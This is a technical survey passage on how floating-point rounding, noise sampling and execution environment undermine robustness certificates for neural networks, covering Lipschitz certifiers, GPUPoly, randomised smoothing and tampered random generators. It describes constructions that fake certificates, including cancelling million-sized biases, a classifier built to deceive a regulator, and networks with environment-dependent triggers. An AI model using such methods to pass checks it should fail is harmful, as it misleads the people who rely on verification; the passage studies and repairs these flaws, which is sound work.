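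The search produced 30 false certificates per network in each of single, double and half precision, the last being a 16-bit format with 11 significant binary digits. The single-precision certificates had radii from about $4\times10^{-8}$ to $2\times10^{-6}$. Murray rechecked every distance and certificate in exact fractions, so rounding in the search can't explain the results.

These radii are far too small to matter for ordinary images. With pixel values from 0 to 1, one brightness step in an 8-bit image is about 0.0039, roughly 2,000 times the largest radius found in single precision, so no two different 8-bit images are that close together. The search also had to move the certified points towards the boundary, so they are not test images.

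Murray therefore ran a search restricted to 8-bit images. It starts from every test image that the certifier approves at the standard radius, which is 0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for Fashion MNIST and 0.141 for CIFAR-10. A gradient attack takes 200 steps inside the ball, with five restarts. After each step, the program rounds the candidate to an 8-bit image, moves it back inside the ball if necessary, and classifies it in single precision. The search found no false certificates on the three naturally trained networks. It can miss counterexamples, so this result doesn't prove that the certificates are true, but it is what we would expect from the inequality above when $e$ is small.

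### Large biases that cancel

An attacker who supplies the network can try to make $e$ larger without changing $L_j$ by adjusting the biases. A Lipschitz constant limits the difference between two outputs, and a constant added to both cancels, so the certifier computes $L_j$ from the weight matrices alone.

Murray added a bias of $B=10^6$ to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network, and chose output biases that subtract its effect again. Let $h$ be the vector of sums that entered that layer's ReLUs before the change, and $W$ the final weight matrix. In real arithmetic,

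$$W(h+B\mathbf 1)-W(B\mathbf 1)=Wh,$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. The million disappears. (It does have one side effect. The sums are now always positive, so the ReLUs in that layer never switch off, and the network computes a slightly different function from the original.)

In single precision, neighbouring numbers close to a million are 1/16 apart. If an entry of $h$ is 0.03, adding a million rounds the result to exactly a million, and subtracting it leaves 0. An entry of 0.04 becomes 0.0625. The final layer then multiplies these large numbers by its weights and adds them up, which causes more rounding. For the other two networks, Murray used biases of three and four million, where neighbouring numbers are 1/4 apart.

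The modified MNIST network looks normal on a benchmark. Its accuracy is 98.33%, compared with 98.40% for the original, and the verified certifier approves 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. The 8-bit search refuted 24 of those certificates, along with 204 for the modified Fashion MNIST network and 370 for the modified CIFAR-10 network. In each case, the test image and the counterexample can both be stored in an ordinary image file, and the distance between them is within the standard radius.

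On MNIST, that is only about one certificate in 400, although the search may have missed others. Anyone who inspected the weights would also notice biases of a million. But the certifier is meant to save users from having to judge a network by its weights, and its output doesn't distinguish the false certificates from the rest.

The Dafny specification describes only networks without biases, so its theorem does not apply to the modified networks. The usual Lipschitz argument still covers them in real arithmetic, and Tobler and colleagues describe adding biases to the specification as straightforward. The false certificates at tiny radii come from the original networks, which have no biases, so they don't depend on this extension.

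### Adding rounding to the check

The deployed model has no useful Lipschitz constant, so the certifier can't be repaired by using one in its check. In the modified MNIST network, the entries 0.03124 and 0.03126 differ by 0.00002, but adding and subtracting a million turns them into 0 and 0.0625. The results differ by about 3,000 times as much as the inputs. Moving the two entries closer to the rounding threshold at 0.03125 makes this ratio larger.

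Murray instead keeps the Lipschitz constant of the theoretical model and bounds the distance between the two models. Write $\hat m_j$ for the margin that the deployed model's scores give. Let $E_{\text{centre}}$ be a bound on $|\hat m_j-m_j|$ at $x$, and $E_{\text{ball}}$ a bound on it at every representable input in the ball. For any such input $x'$,

$$\begin{aligned}
\hat m_j(x') &\ge m_j(x')-E_{\text{ball}}\\
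&\ge m_j(x)-L_j\varepsilon-E_{\text{ball}}\\
&\ge \hat m_j(x)-E_{\text{centre}}-L_j\varepsilon-E_{\text{ball}}.
\end{aligned}$$

The first line passes from the deployed model to the theoretical one at $x'$, the second applies the Lipschitz bound, and the third returns to the deployed model at $x$. The deployed model keeps its class throughout the ball if the last expression is positive for every competing class, so the new check is

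$$\hat m_j(x)>L_j\varepsilon+E_{\text{centre}}+E_{\text{ball}}.$$

The main task is to compute the two error terms. In the standard model of floating-point arithmetic, each operation returns the exact result multiplied by $1+\delta$, where $|\delta|$ is at most $u$, which is $2^{-24}$ in single precision. (Products very close to zero need a small extra term.) For a sum of $n$ products, the total error is at most $(1+u)^n-1$ times the sum of the products' absolute values, or roughly $nu$ times that sum when $nu$ is small. This bound holds for every order of addition, so the user doesn't need to know which order the machine uses.

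These errors then pass through the network. Let $D_\ell$ bound the distance between the two models' outputs after layer $\ell$. The input is the same for both, so $D_0=0$, and for each hidden layer

$$D_\ell=\alpha_\ell D_{\ell-1}+\beta_\ell .$$

Here $\alpha_\ell$ is the most the layer can magnify the error it receives. It is slightly larger than the most the layer's matrix can stretch a vector. The term $\beta_\ell$ is the rounding error the layer itself adds, which grows with the largest activations that can reach the layer from any input in the ball. A similar formula turns the error at the last hidden layer into a bound on the margin.

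This calculation accounts for large biases because they make the activations large. In the modified MNIST network, the last hidden layer has 128 neurons with a bias of a million each, so its activations may have a norm of more than 11 million. Multiplying that by the relative rounding error of the final layer gives about 87. The bound on the margin's error is therefore at least 87 times the norm of the final weights involved, and subtracting it would make any realistic margin negative.

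The error formula fails if a calculation overflows, meaning its result is too large for the number format and becomes infinite. The certifier therefore has to show that no input in the ball can cause overflow. For each layer, it uses the previous layer's error bound to work out how large the incoming values can be, checks that nothing in the layer can overflow, and then computes the layer's own error bound.

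The new certifier rejects every false certificate that the two searches found. On the modified networks, it approves nothing at the standard radii.

### What the repair costs

The stricter check also rejects some true certificates. Murray measured this on six networks in single precision. The networks cover the three image sets above, EMNIST (handwritten letters and digits), and HIGGS (a two-class particle physics problem with 28 numerical features per example).

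| Network | L2 radius | Certified, real arithmetic | Certified, rounding included | With measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS, 1,024 neurons per layer | 0.1 | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

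The large loss on CIFAR-10 is due to the inputs, not the size of the network. The 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and loses only 1.16 percentage points. The rounding allowance grows with the norm of the input, while the term $L_j\varepsilon$ grows with the radius. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and a typical norm of about 29, which is 207 times the radius. On the EMNIST network, that ratio is 35. The average rounding allowance is therefore slightly larger than the average $L_j\varepsilon$ on CIFAR-10, but only 8% of it on EMNIST.

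Most of the lost CIFAR-10 certificates are probably true, since the 8-bit search refuted none of them and the error bounds assume the worst possible rounding in every layer. An engineer can replace part of that assumption with measurement by running the network in both single and double precision before deployment and recording the difference between the two runs at $x$. Adding a bound on the double-precision run's much smaller error gives a valid and much tighter bound at $x$. The double-precision run also shows how large the activations are at $x$. Adding the most they can change within the ball limits their size throughout it, which tightens $E_{\text{ball}}$. On CIFAR-10, this recovers just over half of the lost certificates.

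The loss is also larger for wider layers, because their sums have more terms. On HIGGS, it rises from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points as the width increases from 128 to 1,024 neurons, but with measurement it stays at or below 1.4 points.

In half precision, the certifier approves nothing on any network. It rejects any network that has a layer with $nu\ge1$, because the bound then allows an error larger than the quantities it describes. Half precision has $u=2^{-11}$, which makes $nu$ 1.5 for the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network. In bfloat16, the format of the billion-parameter LipNeXt networks, the same rule would exclude every layer with 256 or more inputs. This may be too pessimistic for real accelerators, which often multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in single precision. Murray names this kind of mixed arithmetic as the next thing to model.

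The new program is fast enough to be practical. It does the computationally heavy part of Gram iteration in double precision and bounds the rounding errors, which cuts the time to calculate the CIFAR-10 constants from many hours to 19.5 seconds. Checking one input takes between 2 and 16 milliseconds on a laptop.

### Comparison with GPUPoly

Müller, Serre and colleagues (2020) introduced GPUPoly, the GPU version of ERAN, in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*. GPUPoly writes each neuron's linear bounds in terms of the previous layer's neurons. To get numerical bounds, it substitutes earlier layers' expressions one layer at a time until the bounds depend only on the input. It does this in interval arithmetic with outward rounding, and widens each product to cover rounding errors in the network's own computation. Müller and colleagues state that the result is sound for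 every rounding mode and every order of operations. They verified the robustness of a 34-layer network with about a million neurons in 34.5 milliseconds.

GPUPoly has to analyse a network in the same precision the network runs in. For a single-precision network, the analysis's outward roundings accumulate until the bounds are almost useless. For a fairer comparison, Murray changed the tool to analyse in double precision while still allowing for single-precision errors in the network's products. The modified version underestimates the errors in additions, so it isn't sound for single precision, and its scores are if anything too high.

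| Network | Lipschitz check, real arithmetic | Lipschitz check, single precision with measurement | GPUPoly, real arithmetic | Modified GPUPoly, single precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 96.73% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 17.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 3.00% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37% | 75.01% | 74.46% | 52.13% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25% | 70.06% | 54.54% | 0.69% |

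The figures are certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, GPUPoly's more detailed analysis achieves higher certified accuracy than the Lipschitz check in real arithmetic, but it loses almost all of its certificates once rounding error is included. GPUPoly adds a rounding allowance to every product, and these allowances multiply as it substitutes backward through the layers. The Lipschitz check subtracts a single total rounding allowance from the margin at the end.

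The two tools also check different regions. GPUPoly works with the L-infinity norm, so Murray gave it a smaller region that fits inside the L2 ball, which makes its task easier. But all five networks were trained to keep their Lipschitz constants small, which favours the Lipschitz check. The table is good evidence that rounding can ruin a precise verifier on networks of this kind, but weaker evidence about which tool would do better on networks with ordinary training.

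### What the new certificates still take on trust

Murray proved every numbered result of the theory in Rocq, a program for writing and checking formal proofs, with standard properties of matrix norms as axioms. But nobody has proved that the certifier itself, about 2,000 lines of Python, implements the theory correctly. Its real-arithmetic core reproduces the outputs of the Dafny program on the three image networks. The parts that handle rounding have no verified program to compare with, and Murray relied on careful auditing. He wrote the Python code with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, according to an earlier version of the paper. An audit can miss mistakes like the bugs in the code by Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, which were a small added constant and a mishandled tie.

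The theory also assumes that the machine follows the standard rounding rules, including those for subnormal numbers, which are so close to zero (below $2^{-126}$ in magnitude for single precision) that the format stores them with fewer significant digits. Some software replaces these numbers with zero to save time. Murray found that TensorFlow does this in single and double precision and offers no supported way to turn it off. He therefore ran the networks through a simple single-threaded program of his own, so the measured results apply to that program and not to TensorFlow.

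This gap looks easy to close. Replacing a subnormal number with zero causes an error of at most $2^{-126}$ per operation, and Murray shows on paper how to include it with almost no penalty in single precision. The Rocq proof doesn't yet cover this. Specialised hardware is a harder problem. Some chips and libraries merge several operations into one or use reduced precision internally, and the certificate doesn't cover a network running on them until somebody has worked out how they round.

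## Randomised smoothing with finite-precision noise and faulty random numbers

Rounding inside the network is less of a problem for randomised smoothing than for the certifiers described so far. The smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier, including one that rounds every sum, as long as the same classifier runs during certification and in use, so there is no need to bound the rounding error layer by layer. But the theorem also requires Gaussian noise, which a computer can only approximate.

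### Certification by sampling

To certify an input $x$ with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, Cohen and colleagues follow four steps:

1. Make 100 noisy copies of $x$, run the base classifier on each, and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Make 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many the base classifier puts in the candidate class.
3. From that count, compute a lower bound $p$ on the true probability of the class. The bound may be too high with a probability of at most 0.1%.
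4. If $p$ is above one half, return the class and the radius $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Otherwise abstain.

The second batch is needed because the candidate may have won the first count partly by luck, so counting the same copies again would bias the estimate upwards. The bound usually comes from the Clopper–Pearson method, which finds the value of $p$ at which a count at least this high would have a 0.1% chance. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies land in the candidate class, $p$ is about 0.989, and with $\sigma=0.5$ the radius is about 1.145. If all of them do, $p$ is $0.001^{1/100000}\approx0.99993$ and the radius is $3.81\sigma$. This is the largest radius possible with 100,000 copies, even if the base classifier gives the same answer everywhere.

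The 0.1% chance of error applies to each certificate separately, so about ten certificates in a test set of 10,000 images could be wrong even without rounding errors.

The certificate guarantees that the ideal smoothed classifier's prediction won't change within the certified radius, but it doesn't guarantee that the deployed program will return an answer. That program takes a vote among fewer noisy copies of the input than certification uses, and abstains if the result is too close. On ImageNet with $\sigma=0.25$, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make the program usually abstain, even inside the certified radius, by choosing a change that leaves the right class with barely more than half of the probability.

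### What the proof assumes about the noise

In Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, the analysis brings out four assumptions:

- The base classifier has no memory of earlier calls. A program that returns class 0 for its first million calls and class 1 afterwards could receive a certificate for class 0 that is useless from then on.
- The noise samples are independent, as the lower bound in step 3 requires.
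- The noise is exactly Gaussian. Libraries turn uniform random numbers into Gaussian ones with methods that are exact in real arithmetic but involve rounding on a computer.
- Noisy copies of nearby inputs overlap. In real arithmetic, Gaussian noise can turn either of two inputs into any value at all, and with similar probabilities if the inputs are close. This is the only reason why votes at $x$ provide information about a neighbour $x'$.

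### A one-line classifier with a false certificate

Voráček and Hein break the last assumption with a base classifier that takes a single number $x$ and compares it with a fixed number $a$:

$$F_a(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } (x\ominus a)\oplus a=x,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The circled signs are subtraction and addition with rounding. In real arithmetic, subtracting $a$ from $x$ and adding it back gives $x$, so the answer would always be 1, but in floating point the two steps can lose some of the digits of $x$.

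They set $a=210/255$, which is the brightness value 210 on a scale from 0 to 1, and used $\sigma=0.5$ with 100,000 noisy copies. Practically every noisy copy of $a$ is classified as 1. To keep the demonstration short, they used a simpler and weaker bound than Clopper–Pearson, which gives $p\approx0.994$ and a certified radius of 1.26, compared with 1.9 under Clopper–Pearson. The input 0 is within this radius, about 0.82 from $a$, but only 46% of its noisy copies are classified as 1, so the smoothed classifier puts it in class 0.

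This is a large error. If class 1 has a probability of 0.994 at $a$, the theorem says that its probability at 0 must be at least

$$\Phi\!\left(2.52-\frac{0.82}{0.5}\right)\approx0.81 .$$

For example, suppose a computer keeps three significant decimal digits, and let $a=0.824$. A noisy copy of 0 can be 0.0123. Subtracting $a$ gives −0.8117, which the computer rounds to −0.812, and adding $a$ back gives 0.012. The last digit is lost, so $F_a$ returns 0. A noisy copy of $a$ can never be 0.0123, because the noise would have to be close to −0.812, where representable numbers are 0.001 apart, and the closest sums to 0.0123 are 0.012 and 0.013. Someone who sees 0.0123 therefore knows that the noise was not added to $a$.

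Even if the noise is perfectly random, adding it leaves a trace of the original input in the last digits of the noisy copy.

### From one number to a thousand images

When the input is a single number, the two sets of noisy copies still overlap considerably. But an image has thousands of values, and if even one value in a noisy copy could not have come from a given image, that image is ruled out as the source.

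Voráček and Hein looked for pairs of brightness values at most two steps apart whose noisy copies were as easy as possible to distinguish. With $\sigma=1$, every starting value of at least 5/255 has such a neighbour for which fewer than 99% of the noisy copies could have come from both. If half of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image are bright enough, the probability that a complete noisy copy could also have come from the altered image is at most

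$$0.99^{1536}\approx2\times10^{-7}.$$

The chance that any of 100,000 noisy copies of the first image could also have come from the second is only about 2%. Without further assumptions about the base classifier, the votes for the first image therefore provide almost no information about the second.

They tested this by applying the one-line check to every value of an image at once. They raised 512 randomly chosen values in each CIFAR-10 test image by one brightness step, an L2 distance of less than 0.09. The share of noisy copies that passed the check fell from nearly 100% to at most 20%, although the certified radius of the original image was about 3.8.

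Voráček and Hein's main proposition concerns 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with the ten classes merged into two. The base classifier stores all 1,000 images. If a noisy input passes the check for a stored image, the classifier returns that image's class. Otherwise it decides by the brightness of the first value. With $\sigma=1$, the standard procedure gives every image the correct class and a certified radius of 3, but every image has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. An attacker can produce it by changing the first value by 240 brightness steps and each of the others by one step, an L2 distance of about 0.97. Voráček and Hein support the proposition computationally and consider 100 noisy copies per image sufficient, since the usual 100,000 would take about a day on a 64-core machine.

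This classifier is useless on new images, but a supplier could combine it with an ordinary network and use it only when the input is close to a stored image. The product would then work normally on other inputs and have large false radii on the test set. Voráček and Hein worry that a company could fake certificates for a regulator in this way, for example under the EU AI Act. The Act's first duties for high-risk systems now apply from December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

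The trick works only if all the calculations use the same precision. If a program converts the pixels in single precision and then switches to double, the low digits are lost before the switch and the false certificates will probably disappear. The trick also requires a classifier built for the purpose. Jin and colleagues had earlier reported floating-point attacks on ordinary smoothed networks, but Voráček and Hein could not reproduce them and suspect that some apparent successes were due to chance in the voting.

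### The parallel with differential privacy

Differential privacy is a way to publish statistics about people without revealing whether any one person is in the data. It adds random noise to each published number so that the result has almost the same distribution with or without that person's record. Like smoothing, it depends on two noise distributions overlapping, and the first smoothing certificates for neural networks used its mathematics.

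In 2012, Ilya Mironov found that ordinary floating-point implementations of this noise can break the privacy guarantee. As Voráček and Hein recount, the lowest bits of a published number can reveal information about the true value. Mironov's attack used Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise, and exploited rounding in the program that generates it, whereas the one-line classifier relies only on rounding from adding the noise. Privacy researchers have since developed noise mechanisms that account for floating point, and some are now part of the OpenDP software framework.

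### Sampling the rounded copy directly

One possible repair is to treat rounding as a second adversarial perturbation, which can change each noisy copy of the input by about $10^{-8}$ in single precision. The certifier would have to prove that the base classifier gives the same answer for every change of that size. For the deep networks that people usually smooth, multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants bounds the network's Lipschitz constant at roughly $10^{30}$ to $10^{130}$, which is too loose to certify even this tiny change.

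Rounding each noisy copy to a coarse grid works better, because it removes the low digits. With a grid spacing of about $10^{-2}$, a single value has about a one-in-a-million chance of being close enough to a rounding threshold for floating-point error to matter. Voráček and Hein estimate that 99.7% of noisy CIFAR-10 images and 86% of noisy ImageNet images would have no such value. But the method doesn't work in half precision, and it still relies on a Gaussian generator whose errors nobody has bounded.

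Their repair keeps the grid and gets rid of the Gaussian generator. Suppose the input is an ordinary image with whole-number brightness values, and measure $\sigma$ in brightness steps. In theory, the procedure adds exact Gaussian noise and rounds the result to a whole number. Rounding a whole number plus noise is the same as adding the rounded noise, so the program only needs whole-number noise $t$ with the right probabilities:

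$$\Pr(t=j)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{j+\frac12}{\sigma}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{j-\frac12}{\sigma}\right).$$

(The program cuts off extreme values, and the lowest and highest grid points receive the remaining probability.)

The program uses a table to draw the noise $t$. For $\sigma=1$, $t$ is −1 or less with probability 0.3085, 0 or less with probability 0.6915, and 1 or less with probability 0.9332. These probabilities serve as thresholds. A uniform random number of 0.5 lies between the first two and gives $t=0$, while 0.7 lies between the second and third and gives $t=1$. The real table has thousands of thresholds, which the program calculates once with as many digits as it needs. It then draws a random 64-bit integer and looks up the corresponding $t$. Adding whole numbers of this size involves no rounding.

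Rounding to the grid can count as the base classifier's first step, so the smoothing theorem applies unchanged. The remaining small error comes from using a 64-bit integer in place of a real number between 0 and 1. It can matter only if the integer falls exactly on a threshold. The chance of this anywhere in 100,000 noisy ImageNet images is less than 4 in a million, and the program can detect it and count the affected image as a vote against the class.

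With this repair, the one-line classifier gets a certified radius of 0.6, which no longer includes the input 0. For ordinary networks, hardly anything changes. These are certified accuracies on 500 CIFAR-10 images:

| Noise $\sigma$ | L2 radius | Standard procedure | Repaired procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.25 | 77.8% | 77.8% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 60.2% | 60.0% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 33.8% | 33.8% |
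| 1 | 2.0 | 11.0% | 11.2% |

In all of Voráček and Hein's CIFAR-10 tests, the results of the two procedures differ by at most one percentage point at any radius. This suggests that ordinary training rarely produces networks that depend on the last digits of their input. The danger is mainly that somebody builds such a network on purpose. Still, I agree with Voráček and Hein that the lack of a counterexample does not prove that the old certificates were true.

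The repair adds little time if the program generates one set of noise and reuses it for every image. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image then takes 9.87 seconds instead of 9.82. Generating new noise for each image raises this to 31.7 seconds, and on ImageNet, with 10,000 copies, it raises the time from 8.65 to 129 seconds. Reusing noise keeps each certificate valid at its stated error probability, but an unlucky set can make many certificates wrong at once.

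To handle an input $x$ whose values are not whole numbers, the program can first move it to the nearest grid point $x'$, certify that point, and subtract the distance between them from the certified radius. For 3,072 values on a grid with a spacing of 1/1000, the distance is at most about 0.028.

### Smoothing with integers only

Some small devices and specialised chips can't do floating-point arithmetic. *Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks* (Lin, Lou and colleagues, 2021) uses integers for both the network and the noise. It stores the weights and activations as 8-bit integers and uses discrete Gaussian noise, which takes each integer $j$ with probability proportional to $e^{-j^2/2\sigma^2}$. This noise is similar to rounded Gaussian noise but not identical.

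The main benefit is speed. On a desktop processor, the average time per image fell from 194.4 to 55.8 seconds on CIFAR-10, and from 159.9 to 29.5 seconds on Caltech-101, a set of photographs in about a hundred categories. Certified accuracy was similar to that of the floating-point version, though slightly lower in a few cases. On an iPhone 11, the floating-point version took more than eight minutes for one CIFAR-10 image.

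Integer arithmetic removes the floating-point errors, but Voráček and Hein could not confirm the proof of the certificate. The method computes the radius from the inverse cumulative distribution function of the discrete noise, which is a step function. With $\sigma=1$, the noise is 0 or less with probability 0.70 and 1 or less with probability 0.94, so the inverse is 1 for every $p$ between these probabilities. The ordinary Gaussian formula gives 0.67 for $p=0.75$ and 1.48 for $p=0.93$. The proof treats each $p$ as if it determined its own boundary, which is false for a step function.

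Lin and colleagues had considered rounded Gaussian noise but rejected it because they thought the effect of rounding would be too hard to calculate. The repair above avoids that calculation by making the rounding part of the base classifier.

### Noise from a tampered generator

Every version of smoothing still needs random bits. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) studied what happens if an attacker controls the random number generator. The attacker changes only the noise, not the network or the certification program.

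The radius formula assumes noise of width $\sigma$ in every direction. If the real noise is narrower or leans to one side, it may reach the other class less often, so $p$ comes out too high. For example, if a flat decision boundary is 0.25 from the input and $\sigma=0.25$, an input with correct noise stays on the right side with probability $\Phi(1)\approx0.84$, and the formula gives a radius of 0.25, the true distance. If the noise is only 80% as wide, the probability rises to $\Phi(1.25)\approx0.89$, and the formula gives 0.31. An attacker can also make the radius too small, so that the user wastes time on more samples or discards good predictions.

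Dahiya and colleagues tampered with PCG64, the default random number generator in the Python library NumPy, and certified 500 CIFAR-10 images using 10,000 noisy copies of each. With the original generator, the procedure classified 374 of the images correctly. The table shows the strongest and weakest settings of the two most effective changes to the generator. The last column shows how many of 1,000 streams, each a million bits long, passed a test that compares the number of ones and zeros. At least 980 streams from a good generator should pass.

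| Change to the noise | Radius more than 1.5 times too large | Largest error | Still correct, of 374 | Streams that passed, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans to one side, strongest | 28% of images | 81 times | 287 | 0 |
| Leans to one side, weakest | 9% | 18 times | 363 | 299 |
| Concentrated near zero, strongest | 26% | 41 times | 349 | 0 |
| Concentrated near zero, weakest | 7% | 6 times | 369 | 309 |

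(The percentages cover images that got the same class with honest and tampered noise.)

The paper's summary combines an error of up to 81 times with a generator that passes the randomness tests of NIST, the US standards institute, but no setting achieved both on million-bit streams. The setting that produced the factor of 81 failed the test above every time. It also lost 87 of the 374 correct answers, which a user who monitors accuracy might notice. The two weakest settings were hard to detect only on shorter streams, and their pass rates fell sharply above 100,000 bits. NIST's stated minimum for the three most sensitive tests is 100 bits, so a tester who follows it could easily miss the tampering. A million bits is not much data here, since it is enough for only about five noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image.

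The factor of 81 is also the maximum for a single image. The largest radius the procedure can certify with these settings is about 0.80, so the correct radius for that image must have been below 0.01. The percentages in the table measure the damage better. In an ImageNet experiment by Cohen and colleagues, attacks succeeded on 17% of images at 1.5 times the certified radius and on 53% at twice the radius, so a user who trusts a radius that is 1.5 times too large faces a real risk.

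The attacker needs access to the random number generator, which is a strong assumption, but cryptography has a precedent. The US National Security Agency promoted Dual_EC_DRBG, a generator with a hidden weakness, and it became a standard and then the default in a widely used security library.

### Testing the noise

As their main defence, Dahiya and colleagues propose testing the finished Gaussian noise as well as the raw bits. Most tests for random number generators look for patterns in the bits, because cryptography needs unpredictable bits. Smoothing needs numbers with the right distribution, which a small change in the bits can distort. However, a third change they tried was the easiest to detect in the raw bits and the hardest to detect in the finished noise.

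No single test reliably detects tampered noise. With 5,000 numbers, the Shapiro–Wilk test, a standard test for Gaussian data, accepted the weakest concentrated noise at NIST's usual threshold. Six such tests, repeated 1,000 times on samples of 100 to a million numbers, detected every tampered generator, but one of them also rejected the untampered PCG64 once the samples reached 100,000 numbers. The researchers recommend using several tests with about 100,000 numbers each. They also want designers to treat the code that shapes the noise as part of the trusted base and have outsiders check the generator's design and code. The repair by Voráček and Hein would not stop this attack, because it assumes fair random bits, which a tampered generator doesn't supply.

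A cryptographically secure generator, whose output no efficient test can distinguish from true randomness, would be a better source. Dahiya and colleagues object that such generators are too slow for many machine-learning programs, which draw huge quantities of random numbers. Reusing the noise largely solves this problem for certification, because a certifier could generate one set slowly, test it thoroughly and use it for every image. The certifier would have to generate the set after the supplier hands over the network, since a supplier who knew the noise in advance could build a network to suit it.

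NIST's guidance is changing slowly. In the abstract of *A Statistical Test Suite for Random and Pseudorandom Number Generators*, Bassham, Rukhin and colleagues (2010) warn that no set of statistical tests can certify a generator for a particular use. In April 2022, before the attack paper appeared, NIST (2022) decided to revise the suite, in particular to reject its use for assessing cryptographic generators. At the end of May 2026, the 2010 edition was still current but marked for revision. *Testing the Tests*, an analysis meant to support the revision, found imprecise constants and wrong examples in the document, as well as bugs in its reference program.

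NIST was also still revising its separate standard for cryptographic generators in April 2026, according to ICMC's *NIST Update on SP 800-90A (DRBGs)* (2026), a conference announcement. The generators this standard approves use hash functions or block ciphers, as NIST's *Random Number Generation Using DRBGs* explains. PCG64 uses neither, so the attack paper's description of it as NIST-certified is doubtful. The other common defaults in 2023 were PyTorch's Philox, which its designers made by deliberately weakening a cipher for speed, and Python's Mersenne Twister, which is unsuitable for security.

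## Networks that behave differently in different execution environments

Randomised smoothing needs the same base classifier during certification and in use, but using the same weights doesn't guarantee the same classifier. A network's scores can differ between two machines, and on a shared server they can change with the number of other requests that arrive at the same moment. These differences are usually tiny, but Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour changes completely because of them. With the same weights and images, one of their networks classifies 98.11% of the MNIST test images correctly in some environments and 0.11% in others.

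### The deployed verification problem

Szász and colleagues state the robustness property for the network that actually runs, where $r(x';\theta,E)$ is again the set of score vectors that the environment $E$ can produce. For a certified class $c$, the deployed verification problem is to decide whether

$$y_c>y_j\quad\text{for every } j\ne c,\ \text{every } y\in r(x';\theta,E)\ \text{and every representable } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon .$$

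This is easier than the usual problem in one respect, because the property only has to hold for the finitely many representable inputs. But each input can have many score vectors, and the property is false if even one of them violates it, however rarely that vector occurs. The number of vectors depends on how much $E$ leaves unspecified. If $E$ fixes the hardware, the libraries and the order of every addition, each input has only one. If $E$ doesn't fix the order, an input's score vectors include every result that some order can produce.

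Suppose the computer with three significant decimal digits is used again, this time to compare the scores of two classes. The first class has a constant score of 3, and the second class's score is the sum of 2000, −2000, 6 and −6. The exact sum is 0, so the first class should win. But numbers near 2000 are 10 apart on this computer, so 2000 + 6 becomes 2010. Subtracting 2000 leaves 10, and subtracting 6 leaves 4, so the second class wins. Of the 15 ways to add these four numbers, not counting swaps of the two sides of an addition, two give 4, two give −4, and eleven give 0.

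### Interval bounds and the order of addition

Interval arithmetic with outward rounding gives an interval that contains the exact sum, whatever order the verifier adds the terms in. Suppose the verifier adds 2000 and −2000, then 6 and −6, and then the two results. No step needs rounding, so the interval is [0, 0]. This is the tightest correct bound on the theoretical model, but it doesn't contain the 4 that the deployed model may compute.

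Szász and colleagues prove that the interval does cover the deployed result if the verifier follows the order of operations that the machine uses. For the order that gives 4, the intervals are

$$[2000,2010]\;\to\;[0,10]\;\to\;[-6,4],$$

and the last one contains both the exact 0 and the deployed 4. The proof takes one operation at a time. If the machine's two operands lie inside the verifier's two intervals, their exact sum lies between the sums of the end points. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so the machine's rounded sum lies between the lower end rounded down and the upper end rounded up.

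This argument fails when the verifier and the machine add terms in different orders, because their intermediate results no longer correspond. A verifier that doesn't know the machine's order therefore needs the smallest and largest results over all orders. It can't try every order, because even ten terms can be added in 34,459,425 ways, and a neuron in the first layer of an MNIST network may add 784 products.

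Szász and colleagues point out that sorting the terms doesn't solve the problem. In the example, the computer gets 0 whether it adds the terms by increasing value, decreasing value, increasing size or decreasing size, so sorting misses the possible results 4 and −4. Adding outward rounding doesn't fix this. Sorting by size still gives the interval [0, 0]. Sorting by value gives [−10, 10], which is wide enough here, but the method fails for other sums. For 1000 and ten 4s, adding from the smallest term upwards gives exactly 1040, while a machine that starts with 1000 rounds away each 4 and returns 1000.

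Szász and colleagues conjecture that finding the order with the most extreme result is NP-hard, which would rule out an efficient method unless P = NP. Even if they are right, a verifier can be safe without knowing the exact extremes. The standard error bound that Murray uses holds for any order of addition, although his machine-checked proof covers only sequential addition. In the example, this bound puts the computed sum within about 60.5 of the exact sum. The real range is from −4 to 4, so the bound is safe but about fifteen times too wide. The difficulty is therefore finding a bound that holds for all orders and is tight enough to certify anything.

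### Sums that reveal the environment

Someone who designs the weights can use this dependence to detect the environment in which the network is running. The earlier sum $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$ can reveal the precision, because single precision loses the 1. In double precision, $2^{53}+1-2^{53}$ can reveal the order of operations, because the machine keeps the 1 only if it cancels the two large numbers first. Since neither sum involves the image, a neuron that computes one of them outputs a constant in any fixed environment, and later layers can use it to switch between two behaviours.

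Unlike the pixel backdoor by Zombori and colleagues, a network with an environment trigger can have a proof that is correct for the theoretical model, where the sum is always 1, but does not apply to a machine where the sum is 0.

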